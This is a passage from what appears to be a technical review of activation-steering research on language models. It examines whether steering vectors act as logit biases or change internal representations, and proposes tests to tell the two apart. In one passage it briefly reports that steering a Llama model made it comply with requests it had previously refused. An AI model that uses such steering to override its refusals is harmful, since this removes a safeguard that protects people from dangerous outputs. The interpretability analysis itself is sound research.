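Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found the same opening when they compared successful and failed attempts. They asked models to answer mathematics problems directly, then subtracted wrong attempts from right ones for each attention head. Right attempts tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. They then steered the eight heads that most promoted the openings of right attempts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for the best layers and chose the last one, where only an MLP follows the heads.

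Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 66.8% to 83.7%, about the same as asking the model to reason step by step. The steered models typically began with "To" and wrote a short derivation. The prompt had discouraged such derivations, so the vector may have done little more than undo that instruction. The vector was still useful, because the model solved many more problems when it wrote out the steps.

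Something similar may explain a result in Yuan and Vlachos's study. Without steering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B gave almost no readable answers on the three extra tests. With steering, it scored between 94% and 100%. They conclude that the vector made the model output a label that happened to be correct. But they list the steered answers on two of the tests as mixed, and forcing a single label could not produce mixed answers that are nearly all correct. The vector may instead have made the model finish with an answer it could already work out.

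### Building a cleaner vector

Yuan and Vlachos suggest three ways to keep the label out of a vector, but test none of them. One is to balance the two sets so that each answer is equally common among successes and failures, which makes $p_+ = p_-$. In the four-item example, the researcher could replace one success with an entailment that the model got right, and one failure with an entailment that it got wrong. Each set would then contain one "contradiction" and one "entailment", so the label would cancel.

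Such a set is hard to collect from a model that never recognises a contradiction. According to the appendix, the successes for Llama were 100 "few-shot" contradiction items, which probably means that the prompts included worked examples. If the failures came from prompts without examples, the vector would also contain that difference. (The main text gives another account, in which the successes were almost all entailments.)

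Balancing may also leave a late vector with little effect. The correct answer is "contradiction" for some items and "entailment" for others, so a fixed vector with no label component depends on later blocks to choose between them.

The other two suggestions are to remove the label directions from the finished vector and to build the vector from data with swapped labels. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested versions of both on other models. Their main task was to classify behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected, with the letters A, B and C as answers. They built vectors with one assignment of letters and then changed the assignment. In all five new assignments, the average effect followed the old letter more than the intended meaning. This happened mainly in later layers. Halfway through the models, the effect followed the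 meaning slightly more than the letter.

To remove the label component, Gao and colleagues found the directions at the steered layer that most affected the difference between the letters' logits. They used gradients, which take the later blocks into account, unlike projecting out the unembedding rows. These directions held 15.4% of the vector's squared length but 96.3% of its effect on the letters. The remainder had 1.0% of the effect and followed meaning no better than the full vector, so removing the label component removed the bias but did not leave a useful vector.

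Swapping labels worked better. Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six possible assignments of letters to meanings, averaged the six vectors and rescaled the average to the original length. They tested the result with all six assignments, with other symbols (X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and with the options in different orders. The table shows how much more each vector favoured the old letter, or its counterpart among the other symbols, than the intended meaning. A negative number means the vector favoured the intended meaning more.

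| Model | Original vector | Average over swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

The averaged vector also had a larger effect than the original when the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected". This shows that it followed the meaning of the answers, but not that it improved the models' judgement. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of situations such as cooking on a boat, which the dataset marks as taboo for an engineer and expected for a chef. A vector that improved judgement should help the model rank the chef's case as more acceptable, but the averaged vector did not improve these rankings under any of four answer formats. It pushed the model towards the meaning "expected" in both situations, so a similar vector for contradictions would probably still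 fail Cross-Rule Transfer.

Even a vector that favors neither word may not represent correctness. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built one correct-minus-wrong vector from questions where the model already assigned the correct answer a higher probability, and another from questions where it assigned the wrong answer a higher probability. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection, though a projection can exaggerate the difference.

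Yu and colleagues then applied one fixed vector to Gemma-3-4B-PT on questions about social bias and safety. It favoured whichever answer the model already gave the highest probability, whether or not that answer was correct. Lowering the sampling temperature would have a similar effect. To isolate correctness, researchers would therefore need to match successes and failures on both the answer word and the probability the model gave each answer.

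## Does alignment with the output explain why steering works?

A vector made to repair reasoning can succeed by raising the score of a single answer word. Billa similarly argues that steering vectors in general work to the extent that they point towards the right words in the unembedding. If so, steering would be mostly a logit bias even in a network's middle layers, and researchers could use the logit lens to predict where it will succeed.

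### The argument step by step

Billa assumes that a model reads its residual stream in a roughly linear way. Let $C$ stand for the final norm followed by the unembedding, which together make up the logit lens. Adding a vector $d$ at layer $\ell$ then gives

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d).$$

On this view, the effect of steering is $C(d)$, the lens's reading of the steering vector. If the lens ranks "Europe" highest for a vector, steering with that vector makes "Europe" more likely. If it favours unrelated words, the effects are unpredictable. Steering should therefore work in layers where the model represents the concept in a form that matches the output words, and fail where it represents the concept in some other form.

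But at any layer before the last, the equation leaves out the mediated effect, so the conclusion follows only if that effect is small. It wasn't small for the penultimate-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained in Qwen. That vector lost about a third of its gain when it skipped a single block.

Even for the direct effect, the formula is only a rough guide, because the norm removes length. In the three-token model, let $h = (1, 1)$ and $d = (1, 0)$. A and B tie in the reading of $h$, and A leads by 1.41 in the reading of $d$, so the formula predicts a lead of 1.41, but the actual lead is 0.63. If $d$ is a tenth as long, the prediction stays at 1.41, while the actual lead falls to just under 0.10. $C(d)$ can therefore be used to rank the words that a vector promotes, but not to predict how strongly it will promote them.

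Billa predicts steerability mainly from the lens accuracy at each layer, which is the share of prompts for which the lens, applied to the model's ordinary states, ranks the correct next word first. There is good reason to expect the two to be linked. Suppose that at some layer the lens ranks "Europe" above "Asia" for every European country and "Asia" above "Europe" for every Asian one. Let $w_E$ and $w_A$ be the rows of the unembedding for the two words. Then $(w_E - w_A)\cdot(g \odot h)$ is positive for every European state and negative for every Asian one, whatever number the norm divides by. The European average minus the Asian average must therefore also favour "Europe" over "Asia", so a steering vector built at that layer has a direct effect in the right direction.

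The lens would score zero if it ranked "the" first for every country, but the difference of averages could still favour "Europe" over "Asia".

### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile combines lens accuracy with two other measurements. One is the probe gap, the accuracy gained when a small nonlinear network corrects the stream before the unembedding. The other is sensitivity, how far the logits move when a short random vector is added to the stream.

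The profile leads to three predictions. If neither the lens nor the network can find the answer, no steering method will work. If only the network can find it, a difference of averages will fail, though more elaborate methods might succeed. If the lens can find it, a difference of averages will be enough.

To test these predictions across concepts, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia" and "even" or "odd". Most families had about 88 prompts per answer. At each layer, Billa took the average state for one answer, the target, and subtracted the average state for the other. Billa then added this difference to the states of prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target's probability rose. Each of the five models had up to 24 usable families. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the lens identified the right continent for up to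 about 70% of prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77.

The table shows the rank correlation between a family's best lens accuracy and its largest steering effect. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the families in the same order. The last column includes only families with a lens accuracy above 10% and gives the number of such families in brackets.

| Model | All families | Lens accuracy above 10% |
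|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14) |

Part of the overall correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without those concepts, the correlation stays high in three models and drops to about 0.5 in the other two. Billa links the difference to model size, but the smallest of the five models has the highest correlation.

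Billa also compared layers within each concept, using five other kinds of question in Gemma-2-2B, such as arithmetic and geography. The correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect was 0.78 over all 130 combinations of question and layer. But both tend to rise towards the output, so depth alone could explain the correlation. It was 0.51 with layer number held constant. That figure covers only these five kinds of question, so we can't use it to judge how much depth contributes to the correlations in the table.

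Another result suggests that depth matters. In three of the five kinds of question, sensitivity to random vectors correlated more strongly with the steering effect than lens accuracy did. For arithmetic, the correlations were −0.99 for sensitivity and 0.72 for lens accuracy. Random vectors are unrelated to the target word, so alignment with the output can't be the whole reason some layers steer better than others.

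The length of the vector may matter too. Billa added each difference of averages at its natural length, which varies widely. In the "even" or "odd" family, the lens was 27% accurate in Gemma, but steering had almost no effect. Billa attributes this to the vector's reading, which ranks the target word below more than 13,000 others. But this vector is also only an eighth as long as the one for continents. Billa lists vector length, lens accuracy and steering effect for ten concepts. From those figures, the rank correlation with steering effect is 0.68 for length and 0.55 for lens accuracy. Ten concepts are too few to choose between the two, but comparing vectors of equal length would help.

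Lens accuracy may also partly measure how easy a question is, since it was close to zero on questions that Gemma got wrong. Gemma's lens readings predicted steering in Llama with a correlation of 0.88, almost as well as Llama's own readings. Billa takes this as a sign that models trained on similar data organise concepts similarly, but the same result would also occur if some prompts were easier for every model.

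The clearest support for Billa's view is that other measures were worse at predicting where steering works. A linear classifier could tell the two groups of states apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in early layers had no effect, so a vector needs more than a difference between two groups of states. The tuned lens is better than the plain lens at reading early layers, but it was worse at choosing where to steer. The layer it picked gave 8% of the best available effect for analogies and 47% for sequences, while the plain lens picked the best layer for both. Because the plain lens ignores what later blocks do, its success suggests that these particular vectors worked mostly through the direct effect. Billa also found that the target word's score in a vector's own reading correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

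The last layer should have provided the cleanest test, since the lens is exact there and steering has only a direct effect. But the readings for that layer look wrong. On geography questions, the lens scored 28% at Gemma's last layer while the model scored 60%, and the two scores should be equal. In a Qwen model, the lens fell to 0.2%. Billa attributes the drop to a mismatch with the norm, but at the last layer the lens applies the same norm as the model. Some widely used software returns the last state with the norm already applied, and applying it again would cause this kind of error. A vector built from such states could also have the wrong length for the stream, which might explain why steering Gemma's last layer had almost no effect on geography.

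### One word as the measure of success

In all of these experiments, success means that one chosen word became more probable. A direct effect can do this without relying on later blocks. The target word is also the same for every prompt in a test, so a logit bias on that word is enough to succeed.

Billa's demonstration with London and Paris has the same limitation. The vector was the average state for prompts with the answer "Paris" minus the average for prompts with the answer "London". Adding it to Gemma-2-2B at layer 13 changed nothing, but when it was added at layer 22 of 26, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steered at layer 13 of 16, placed the British government in Paris and then added that the French government is based there.

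That last continuation is easier to explain if the vector made the model output the word "Paris" and the model then continued from its own text. A bias on "Paris" would probably have produced something similar. The continuation is hard to explain if the vector had changed the model's internal representation of the world so that the British government was in Paris.

Billa's example with refusals goes beyond a single word. Steering Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layer 13 made it comply with requests that it had refused. Across layers, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.945) with how well the steering direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Billa did not use the lens here, so the example doesn't test alignment with the output.

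### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

Function vectors are a harder case for the alignment claim, because the right answer changes with the prompt. Todd and colleagues applied the final norm and the unembedding to each vector and looked at the most probable tokens. In most tasks, these were possible answers, as the alignment claim would predict. The past-tense vector gave verbs such as "received" and "changed", and the capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But the antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "lesser" and "negate", and the English-to-French vector gave nonsense.

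They then tested whether these words were enough to account for what the vectors did. They turned a function vector into a probability for every token, kept the 100 most probable tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. Call this distribution $Q_{100}$. Next, they used optimisation to find a new vector whose own reading matched it:

$$\hat v_{100} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{100},\, D(v)\big).$$

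Here $D(v)$ is the distribution obtained by applying the norm, the unembedding and the softmax to $v$, and CE is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. The match was very close for all six tasks. Finally, they steered with the new vector on prompts without worked examples. They also repeated the procedure with all 50,000 or so tokens instead of the top 100. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

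| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Copies that promote the same top words as the original function vectors scored between 4% and 6% on four tasks, about what GPT-J averages with no vector. If the originals worked by promoting those words, the copies should have worked about as well. The later blocks must therefore have used something in the originals that can't be seen from their top words.

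Length could account for some of the lost accuracy. Multiplying $v$ by any positive number leaves $D(v)$ unchanged, so the optimisation does not determine the rebuilt vector's length, and a vector that is too short or too long might fail for that reason alone. Still, the rebuilt vector for capital cities kept most of its accuracy.

Matching all the token scores restored most of the accuracy for antonyms, capitalisation and French. This is weak evidence for the alignment claim, because some 50,000 token scores tightly constrain a vector with only a few thousand entries. A vector that matches all of them is close to the original direction, including whatever parts of it the later blocks use. The other three vectors still lost between 42% and 65% of their accuracy. The remaining mismatch had little effect on the output word scores, but it may have been larger in directions that the unembedding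 barely amplifies and later blocks do use.

Capital cities are a partial exception. A vector that raises every capital's score equally doesn't change their ranking. After "France", the model probably already scores "Paris" above "Madrid", so raising all capitals could be enough to produce "Paris". However, results for this task varied widely between runs, so using 100 tokens may have worked better than using all of them only by chance.

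Todd and colleagues also compared tasks that share the same set of answers, such as naming the capital of the first or last country in a list. A general push towards capitals can't determine which country the model uses. To build a vector for the last country's capital, they started with the vector for the first country's capital, added the one for copying the last item and subtracted the one for copying the first. With this vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten worked examples. This suggests that parts of the vectors related to position in the list, though GPT-J may have favoured the last country anyway because it is nearest to the answer. Similar combinations for antonyms and French translation reached only 7% and 6%.

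In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) extended the method from word tasks to steps of reasoning. They recorded the hidden states of Microsoft's Phi-4 while it worked on problems such as finding a short route through a set of points. They grouped the states into 50 clusters and used the tokens in each cluster to identify the step it stood for, such as picking the nearest neighbour. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads and used the result as a steering vector. Steering with these vectors made Phi, Qwen and Llama models carry out the corresponding steps more often.

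A change in how a model reasons is better evidence than a rise in one word's probability that steering does more than bias the output, but the vector might cause that change by promoting words characteristic of the states in a cluster. If it raises the score of "nearest", the model may write the word and then carry out the comparison that usually follows, much as "To" led Qwen into a step-by-step solution. A bias on output words could therefore also explain more frequent nearest-neighbour steps.

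### Steering where the lens finds no answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the lens didn't show the answer, and tested this on 12 tasks with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each steering vector was the average state at the end of prompts with five worked examples, minus the average for the same questions without examples. Nadaf tried a range of layers and strengths and reported the best result.

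A task counted as steerable in a model if more than 10% of the steered answers were correct. It counted as readable if, at some layer, the lens ranked the first token of the correct answer in its top ten for more than 10% of unsteered prompts. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and readable. Three were readable but not steerable, the pattern Nadaf had expected. Ten were steerable but not readable. In the most striking case, naming capital cities in the Llama base model, steering reached 88% at layer 4, while the lens never got above 5.6%.

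The paper's 88% comes from the best of eight prompt templates, and the average over all eight is 66.5%. The paper reports ten steerable but unreadable cases in its main analysis and 14 in another. One of the ten, naming the category a word belongs to, has an average accuracy of 8.5% in the Llama base model and qualifies only because its best template reached 40%. Nadaf claims that steering did at least as well as the lens in every case, but the full table has exceptions, such as English to Spanish in the Mistral base model, where the lens scored 100% and steering 92%.

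According to the summary, steering works best at layers 2 to 8, while answers become readable only at layers 28 to 32. These ranges fit some tasks better than others. The average best layer for steering was between 11 and 13 in the Llama and Mistral models, which have 32 layers, and about 21 in Gemma, which has 42. Where answers became readable at all, this typically happened 12 layers after the best layer for steering. Even a 12-layer gap is a problem for Billa's second prediction, because steering with differences of averages worked at layers where the answer was not yet readable through the lens.

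Nadaf's conclusion that the vectors act through pathways invisible to the unembedding is harder to accept, because any effect a vector has on the output must eventually pass through the unembedding. The lens is exact at the last layer, so if the steered model's next token is the right answer, the lens must show it there.

Nadaf applied the lens to steered states. For capital cities in the Llama base model, the correct first token appeared in the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer, although steering worked most of the time. The answer may have looked hidden when it was not, for any of three reasons. It may usually have come a few tokens later, since Nadaf accepted it anywhere in the first five. Nadaf may have checked for the wrong token, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens. Or the two measurements may have used different layers or strengths.

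The same problem affects Nadaf's contrast between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens's score for object colours from about 1% to 92%. In Llama and Gemma, the scores for the unreadable tasks hardly changed. Nadaf suggests that vectors write the answer into the stream in Mistral, and redirect attention or MLP activity in the other two. But a correct first token must be readable at the last layer in all of these models, so the contrast may only reflect how the models begin their answers.

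The lens readings of the vectors themselves are more informative. Even when a vector achieved over 90% accuracy, its top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". The lens is unreliable for finding what an early state contains, but it does show a vector's direct effect on the output, which here is to promote fragments like "deo". If the model then produces the right plural, later blocks probably produced most of the vector's effect on the answer.

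A list of the top 50 tokens can still miss a vector that raises thousands of plurals slightly, with none of them near the top, and that slight rise could be enough to make the model answer "dogs" instead of "dog". In the Llama base model, the vector for naming a word's first letter did favour a whole category. Most of its top tokens were single characters, though usually not the right ones. The model could then have chosen among the letters by itself, as with capital cities.

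Nadaf also checked whether a better decoder could find the missing answers in the unsteered states. A simplified tuned lens, which rescales each entry of the stream and adds an offset, recovered only one of the 14 cases. The decoder's limits make this failure weaker evidence, not especially strong evidence as Nadaf believes, because a more flexible decoder might have succeeded. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, for instance, can also mix the entries with one another.

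The other decoder was a small nonlinear network, trained on 80% of the inputs and tested on the rest. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on randomly reassigned answers. By this test, five of the ten cases in the main analysis were readable after all. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the network ranked the right first letter in its top ten for 91% of new words, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens.

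The five remaining cases provide little evidence. Three concern the colours of objects, and the data contain only about eight colours. Even the control network scored 88% or more by listing the common ones, so a top-ten score could hardly reveal any further knowledge. The network also did poorly on other tasks. On plurals it scored zero in both Gemma models, where the lens scored 80% and 90%. Most plurals probably occur only once in the data, so the network would have had to predict words it had never seen as answers.

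### One target word or a different answer each time

Billa's and Nadaf's papers are both single-author preprints by independent researchers, and both have some internal inconsistencies. Their main results are still easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they test vectors on different tasks. Billa's vectors push the model toward one word, such as "Paris", on every prompt. The function vectors of Nadaf and of Todd and colleagues have to produce a word that depends on the prompt, such as "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big".

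A fixed bias can do only part of the second job. If the unsteered model tends to repeat the given word, no fixed bias can make it answer "cold" after "hot" and "hot" after "cold", for the same reason that none can pass the move-swap control. A vector that produces both answers must act through later blocks. If the model already ranks the opposite above other adjectives but below words such as "the", a bias that raises all adjectives might be enough.

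This difference also helps explain why the best layers differ. A vector that promotes one word needs no further computation, so it can be added near the output. A vector that makes the model look up a different answer for each prompt has to be added before the blocks that perform the lookup, which fits the late-layer drop that Todd and colleagues found.

The two papers also steered at different strengths. Billa's main tests used each vector at its natural length, whereas Nadaf tried strengths of up to five times that length and kept the best. Some of Billa's vectors might have worked in middle layers if they had been longer. Neither paper compares both kinds of vector at the same layers and strengths, with the same measure of success.

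Billa predicts that steering with a difference of averages will have a negligible effect if lens accuracy stays below 5% at every layer. For first letters in the Llama base model, Nadaf's lens had the right answer in its top ten tokens for 0% of prompts, yet steering raised average accuracy from 17% to 36%. If that 0% is accurate, Billa's prediction is wrong for function vectors. But the two papers' lens results are hard to reconcile. In the same Llama model, Billa's lens ranked the right answer first for 68% of geography questions, while Nadaf's had the right capital in its top ten for 5.6% of prompts. The questions differed, but a gap that large may well come from how the two papers matched tokens.

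Research on sparse autoencoders draws a related distinction. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A feature can be described by the text that activates it or by what the model writes when the feature is added to the stream. Nadaf, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in 2025 that features that do well by the first description rarely do well by the second. A feature that activates whenever a text mentions the sea may therefore be a poor choice for making a model write about the sea.

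Billa expects such features to be most useful in layers where the model holds a concept in a form the lens can't read, but leaves testing this to future work. Nadaf's results suggest that the test should include plain differences of averages, since they work in some of those layers when the target is a task.

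## Tests that separate a logit bias from a change in representation

A researcher with access to a model's weights can measure how closely a steering vector acts like a logit bias, most directly by finding the best possible bias and checking which of the vector's effects it fails to reproduce. Yuan and Vlachos did a rough version of this test, but they biased only the labels, chose the size of the bias themselves and mostly compared accuracy.

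### Fitting the best bias

Start with a few thousand contexts and run the model on each one with and without steering. For context $c$, let $z_c$ be the unsteered logits, $p_c$ the unsteered probabilities and $p'_c$ the steered ones. A logit bias $b$, with one entry per token, and a temperature $\tau$ would give the probabilities

$$q_c = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_c}{\tau} + b\right).$$

Both $b$ and $\tau$ are the same in every context. The formula includes a temperature because a long vector can flatten the distribution through the final norm. The matched logit bias is the pair $(b, \tau)$ that minimises

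$$\sum_c \mathrm{KL}(p'_c \,\|\, q_c), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

over half of the contexts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. On the other half, the share of the steering effect that the bias explains is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \mathrm{KL}(p'_c \,\|\, q_c)}{\sum_c \mathrm{KL}(p'_c \,\|\, p_c)}.$$

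A score of 1 means the bias reproduces the steered model exactly, and a score of 0 means it matches the steered model no better than the unsteered model does. The score combines standard parts, but steering studies don't seem to report it.

At the minimum of the fit, the derivative with respect to each $b_t$ is zero, so every token has the same average probability under the matched bias as under steering, across the contexts used for fitting. The bias therefore makes "sad" as common in those contexts as the vector does, whatever the vector does inside the model. Counting sad words can't distinguish the two, so tests have to compare where the words appear.

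Suppose "sad" and "happy" are the only possible next words, and are equally likely in a film review and in a recipe. One vector adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "sad" in both, which raises its probability to 88%. A bias of 2.0 reproduces this exactly. Another vector adds 3.1 in the review and nothing in the recipe, so the probability of "sad" rises to 96% in the review and stays at 50% in the recipe. The matched bias is now 0.99, which puts "sad" at 73% in both. This gives the right average, but it is too weak for the review and too strong for the recipe. If new reviews and recipes behave the same way, $E$ is only 42%.

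With film reviews alone, a bias of 3.1 would have explained everything. A high score is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a wider range of contexts. It helps to leave whole kinds of text, such as recipes or computer code, out of the fit. Reporting $E$ separately for each kind also helps, because a few contexts in which steering has a very large effect could otherwise dominate the total.

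Very large steering strengths can also produce a misleadingly high score. At these strengths, the model gives nearly the same probabilities in every context, and a bias with a high temperature can reproduce them regardless of what the vector does at normal strengths. Researchers should therefore run the test at the strength used for the original result, and preferably at a weaker one too.

A low score can also result from overfitting. The fit has one bias per token, and most tokens almost never have a high probability in a few thousand contexts, so their biases may fit noise. Penalizing large biases helps, as does restricting $b$ to the form $W_U(g \odot u)$, which leaves only the entries of $u$ to fit and can still represent the bias from any vector added after the last block.

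Even a vector added after the last block won't score exactly 1, because the norm rescales it differently in each context, so its score there is a better baseline than 1. If the same vector scores 0.97 after the last block and 0.95 when added at layer 13, the later blocks have done little to it that depends on context. A drop to 0.60 would show that they have done much more that depends on context, but not that they use the vector as information about sadness.

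### Two words in many contexts

The log-odds test needs only two words. For words $a$ and $b$, compute the shift

$$\Delta_c = \log\frac{p'_a}{p'_b} - \log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

in each context. The vectors from the example give 2.0 and 2.0, and 3.1 and 0. Changes in probability would be less useful, because they vary between contexts even under a fixed bias.

The individual shifts matter more than their average, because the second vector's shifts average 1.55, the same as a plain bias of 1.55. The usual measure of steerability is based on an average. Braun steered at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, averaged the logit difference between two answers over all test items at each strength, and took the slope of the best-fitting line. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also uses the slope of an average. With either method, a constant shift can give the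 same slope as one that is large in reviews and absent in recipes.

The norm complicates the test. For a vector added after the last block, if $x_c$ is the unsteered log-odds,

$$\Delta_c = \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right)x_c + \frac{\alpha}{r'}\,(b_a - b_b).$$

Suppose that steering increases the residual stream's norm so that $r/r' = 0.8$, and that $r'$ is the same in both contexts. Shifts of 2.0 and 1.4 could then come from a plain bias if the unsteered log-odds differ by 3, which is ordinary. Shifts of 3.1 and 0 would require a difference of 15.5, or a factor of about five million in the odds, so the change in norm is unlikely to explain them.

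Plotting $\Delta_c$ against $x_c$ helps to detect this, because a bias with the same rescaling everywhere gives a straight line. Alternatively, the researcher can hold the norm's scale at its unsteered value $r$, as Stolfo and colleagues did. For a last-layer vector, $r\Delta_c$ should then be the same in every context.

A constant shift doesn't prove that the vector acts on words, however. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, by an amount that doesn't depend on the input. Its main experiments ask Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say a given statement. Each set of statements concerns one persona, such as a psychopath. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements, and "No" fits it for the rest. A bias towards "Yes" and a shift towards the persona then change the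 log-odds of "Yes" against "No" in different ways:

| Vector | Items where "Yes" fits | Items where "No" fits |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to "Yes" | +2 | +2 |
| Adds 2 to the persona | +2 | −2 |

If the researcher instead compares the answer that fits the persona with the other answer, the shift towards the persona is +2 everywhere and the bias averages zero, so both comparisons are worth reporting. The paper's formula predicted the model's behaviour with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. But these predictions were for steering strengths left out of the fit, so they don't test whether every statement shifts by the same amount.

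Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the shift for each item in 36 datasets of questions about behaviour, using the same model and layer as Braun's thesis. For about a third of the items, steering lowered the score of the answer that fitted the behaviour, relative to the other answer's score. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

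A fixed bias towards one word could also produce reversals, so reversals alone don't show that the effect depends on context. One item in Braun's thesis tests willingness to manipulate people with a promise to communicate one's true motives clearly, so the answer that indicates willingness is "No". A vector that only raises "Yes" moves this item the wrong way. If "Yes" and "No" are the matching answers equally often, such a vector moves half of all items the wrong way. A dataset with 50% reversals is therefore compatible with both a word bias and a vector that has no consistent effect.

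In a balanced dataset, 3% is much too low for a bias towards "Yes" or "No", but a flatter distribution could still produce it. If a model rejects a behaviour on nearly every item, pulling all its log-odds towards zero makes the fitting answer more likely nearly every time, without favouring either word or the behaviour itself. The plot against $x_c$ would show this too.

### Replaying the text

When a steered model writes a long passage, later words may depend on what it has already written, on cached states that steering altered, or on both. Replay separates these effects by feeding the steered model's tokens to the unsteered model and comparing the two models' residual streams at every block and position.

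For a last-layer vector, the two streams must be identical up to the point of injection. If they aren't, the first thing to check is whether the code added the vector one block too early. Small differences can also come from rounding, because software may process a finished text in one pass but generate a new one token by token. Replaying a passage from the unsteered model shows how large these differences normally are. Replays should use the saved token IDs, because converting a passage to text and back can split its words differently.

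Adding a vector at layer 13 leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged for the same input. The later states will differ, if only because the vector remains in the residual stream, so a difference in hidden states is almost no evidence of a change in representation.

A more informative test is to switch the vector off after, say, fifty tokens and compare two continuations. One uses the cache from the steered run, and the other uses a cache that the unsteered model has rebuilt from the same fifty tokens. If both give the same next-word probabilities, the lasting effect comes entirely from the words. If they differ, the altered keys and values have an effect of their own. That effect may still be only a push towards "sad", so the researcher should fit a matched logit bias to the difference between the two continuations.

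The comparison has to use the same text in the steered and unsteered runs. A passage about a funeral will produce states associated with sadness in any competent model, steered or not. If we compared a steered run on that passage with an unsteered run on a passage about gardening, we would attribute the text's effect to the steering vector.

### Taking the target words out

Another approach is to stop the vector from raising its target words directly and see what remains. Let $w_t$ be the unembedding row for a target word and $\bar w$ the average row over the vocabulary. For each target word, make a column $g \odot (w_t - \bar w)$, and call the matrix of these columns $U$. The vector without its target-word directions is

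$$v_\perp = v - U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top v.$$

$v_\perp$ gives every target word the same bias as the average token when it is added after the last block. Subtracting $\bar w$ matters because only differences between biases affect the output. Without the subtraction, "sad" would get a bias of zero, but if most other words had a bias of −2, the vector would still favour "sad".

If $v_\perp$, added at layer 13, still makes "sad" more likely, the rise may come from later blocks, which would be evidence of a mediated effect. But it may also come from the norm, or from lower scores for the words that compete with "sad" in that context. Adding $v_\perp$ after the last block instead shows how much of the rise the norm and the lower scores account for.

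Synonyms are weaker evidence than they seem. The row for "gloomy" is probably similar but not identical to the row for "sad", so some of the vector's direct push towards "gloomy" remains after the removal. Consequences, such as a bereaved character turning down an invitation, are better evidence, but the model might still write "gloomy" first and continue from that word. To avoid this, the researcher can fix a neutral text and compare the probabilities of "accepted" and "declined" at the end. As with the rhyme questions, a second version should reverse which word fits.

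Banning the target words during generation is simpler, and it also cancels any increase in their logits that comes from later blocks. The comparison needs an unsteered model with the same ban, since the ban alone can change the text.

If nothing useful remains after the removal, as with the answer letters of Gao and colleagues, the result is hard to interpret. The vector may never have contained anything else. The model may also use overlapping directions for the word "sad" and for sadness, in which case the removal deletes both. Or the shortened vector may be too weak. Restoring its original length tests that last possibility, and removing an equally large part of the vector in random directions shows how much damage any removal of that size does.

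This test is still needed when the answer words are neutral. When Yuan and Vlachos replaced "entailment" and "contradiction" with "A" and "B" or with "Yes" and "No" in a pilot, their vectors aligned with the new labels.

It is safer to choose which words to remove by measuring changes in the logits than by finding the words closest to the steering vector. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) trains a steering vector to help distinguish human writing from machine writing. With Llama-3-8B, the vector's alignment with the unembedding rows was a poor guide to which logits changed, and the top 50 tokens by each measure did not overlap. Removing the words closest to the vector would have missed the ones it promoted most.

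The effect of this vector after the remaining layers also differed between human and machine text. This counts against a plain logit bias, which would shift both uniformly. It is not good evidence that the model represents authorship, because the vector was meant to separate the two.

A researcher can retrain a learned vector with the unwanted directions ruled out. Sinii and colleagues did something similar in middle layers, training two vectors orthogonal to the original ones, but neither matched the original accuracy. A more relevant test here would be to train a last-layer vector in Qwen without the direction for "To". If it did as well as the original, "To" would be only one of several useful openings.

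### Starting the answer by hand

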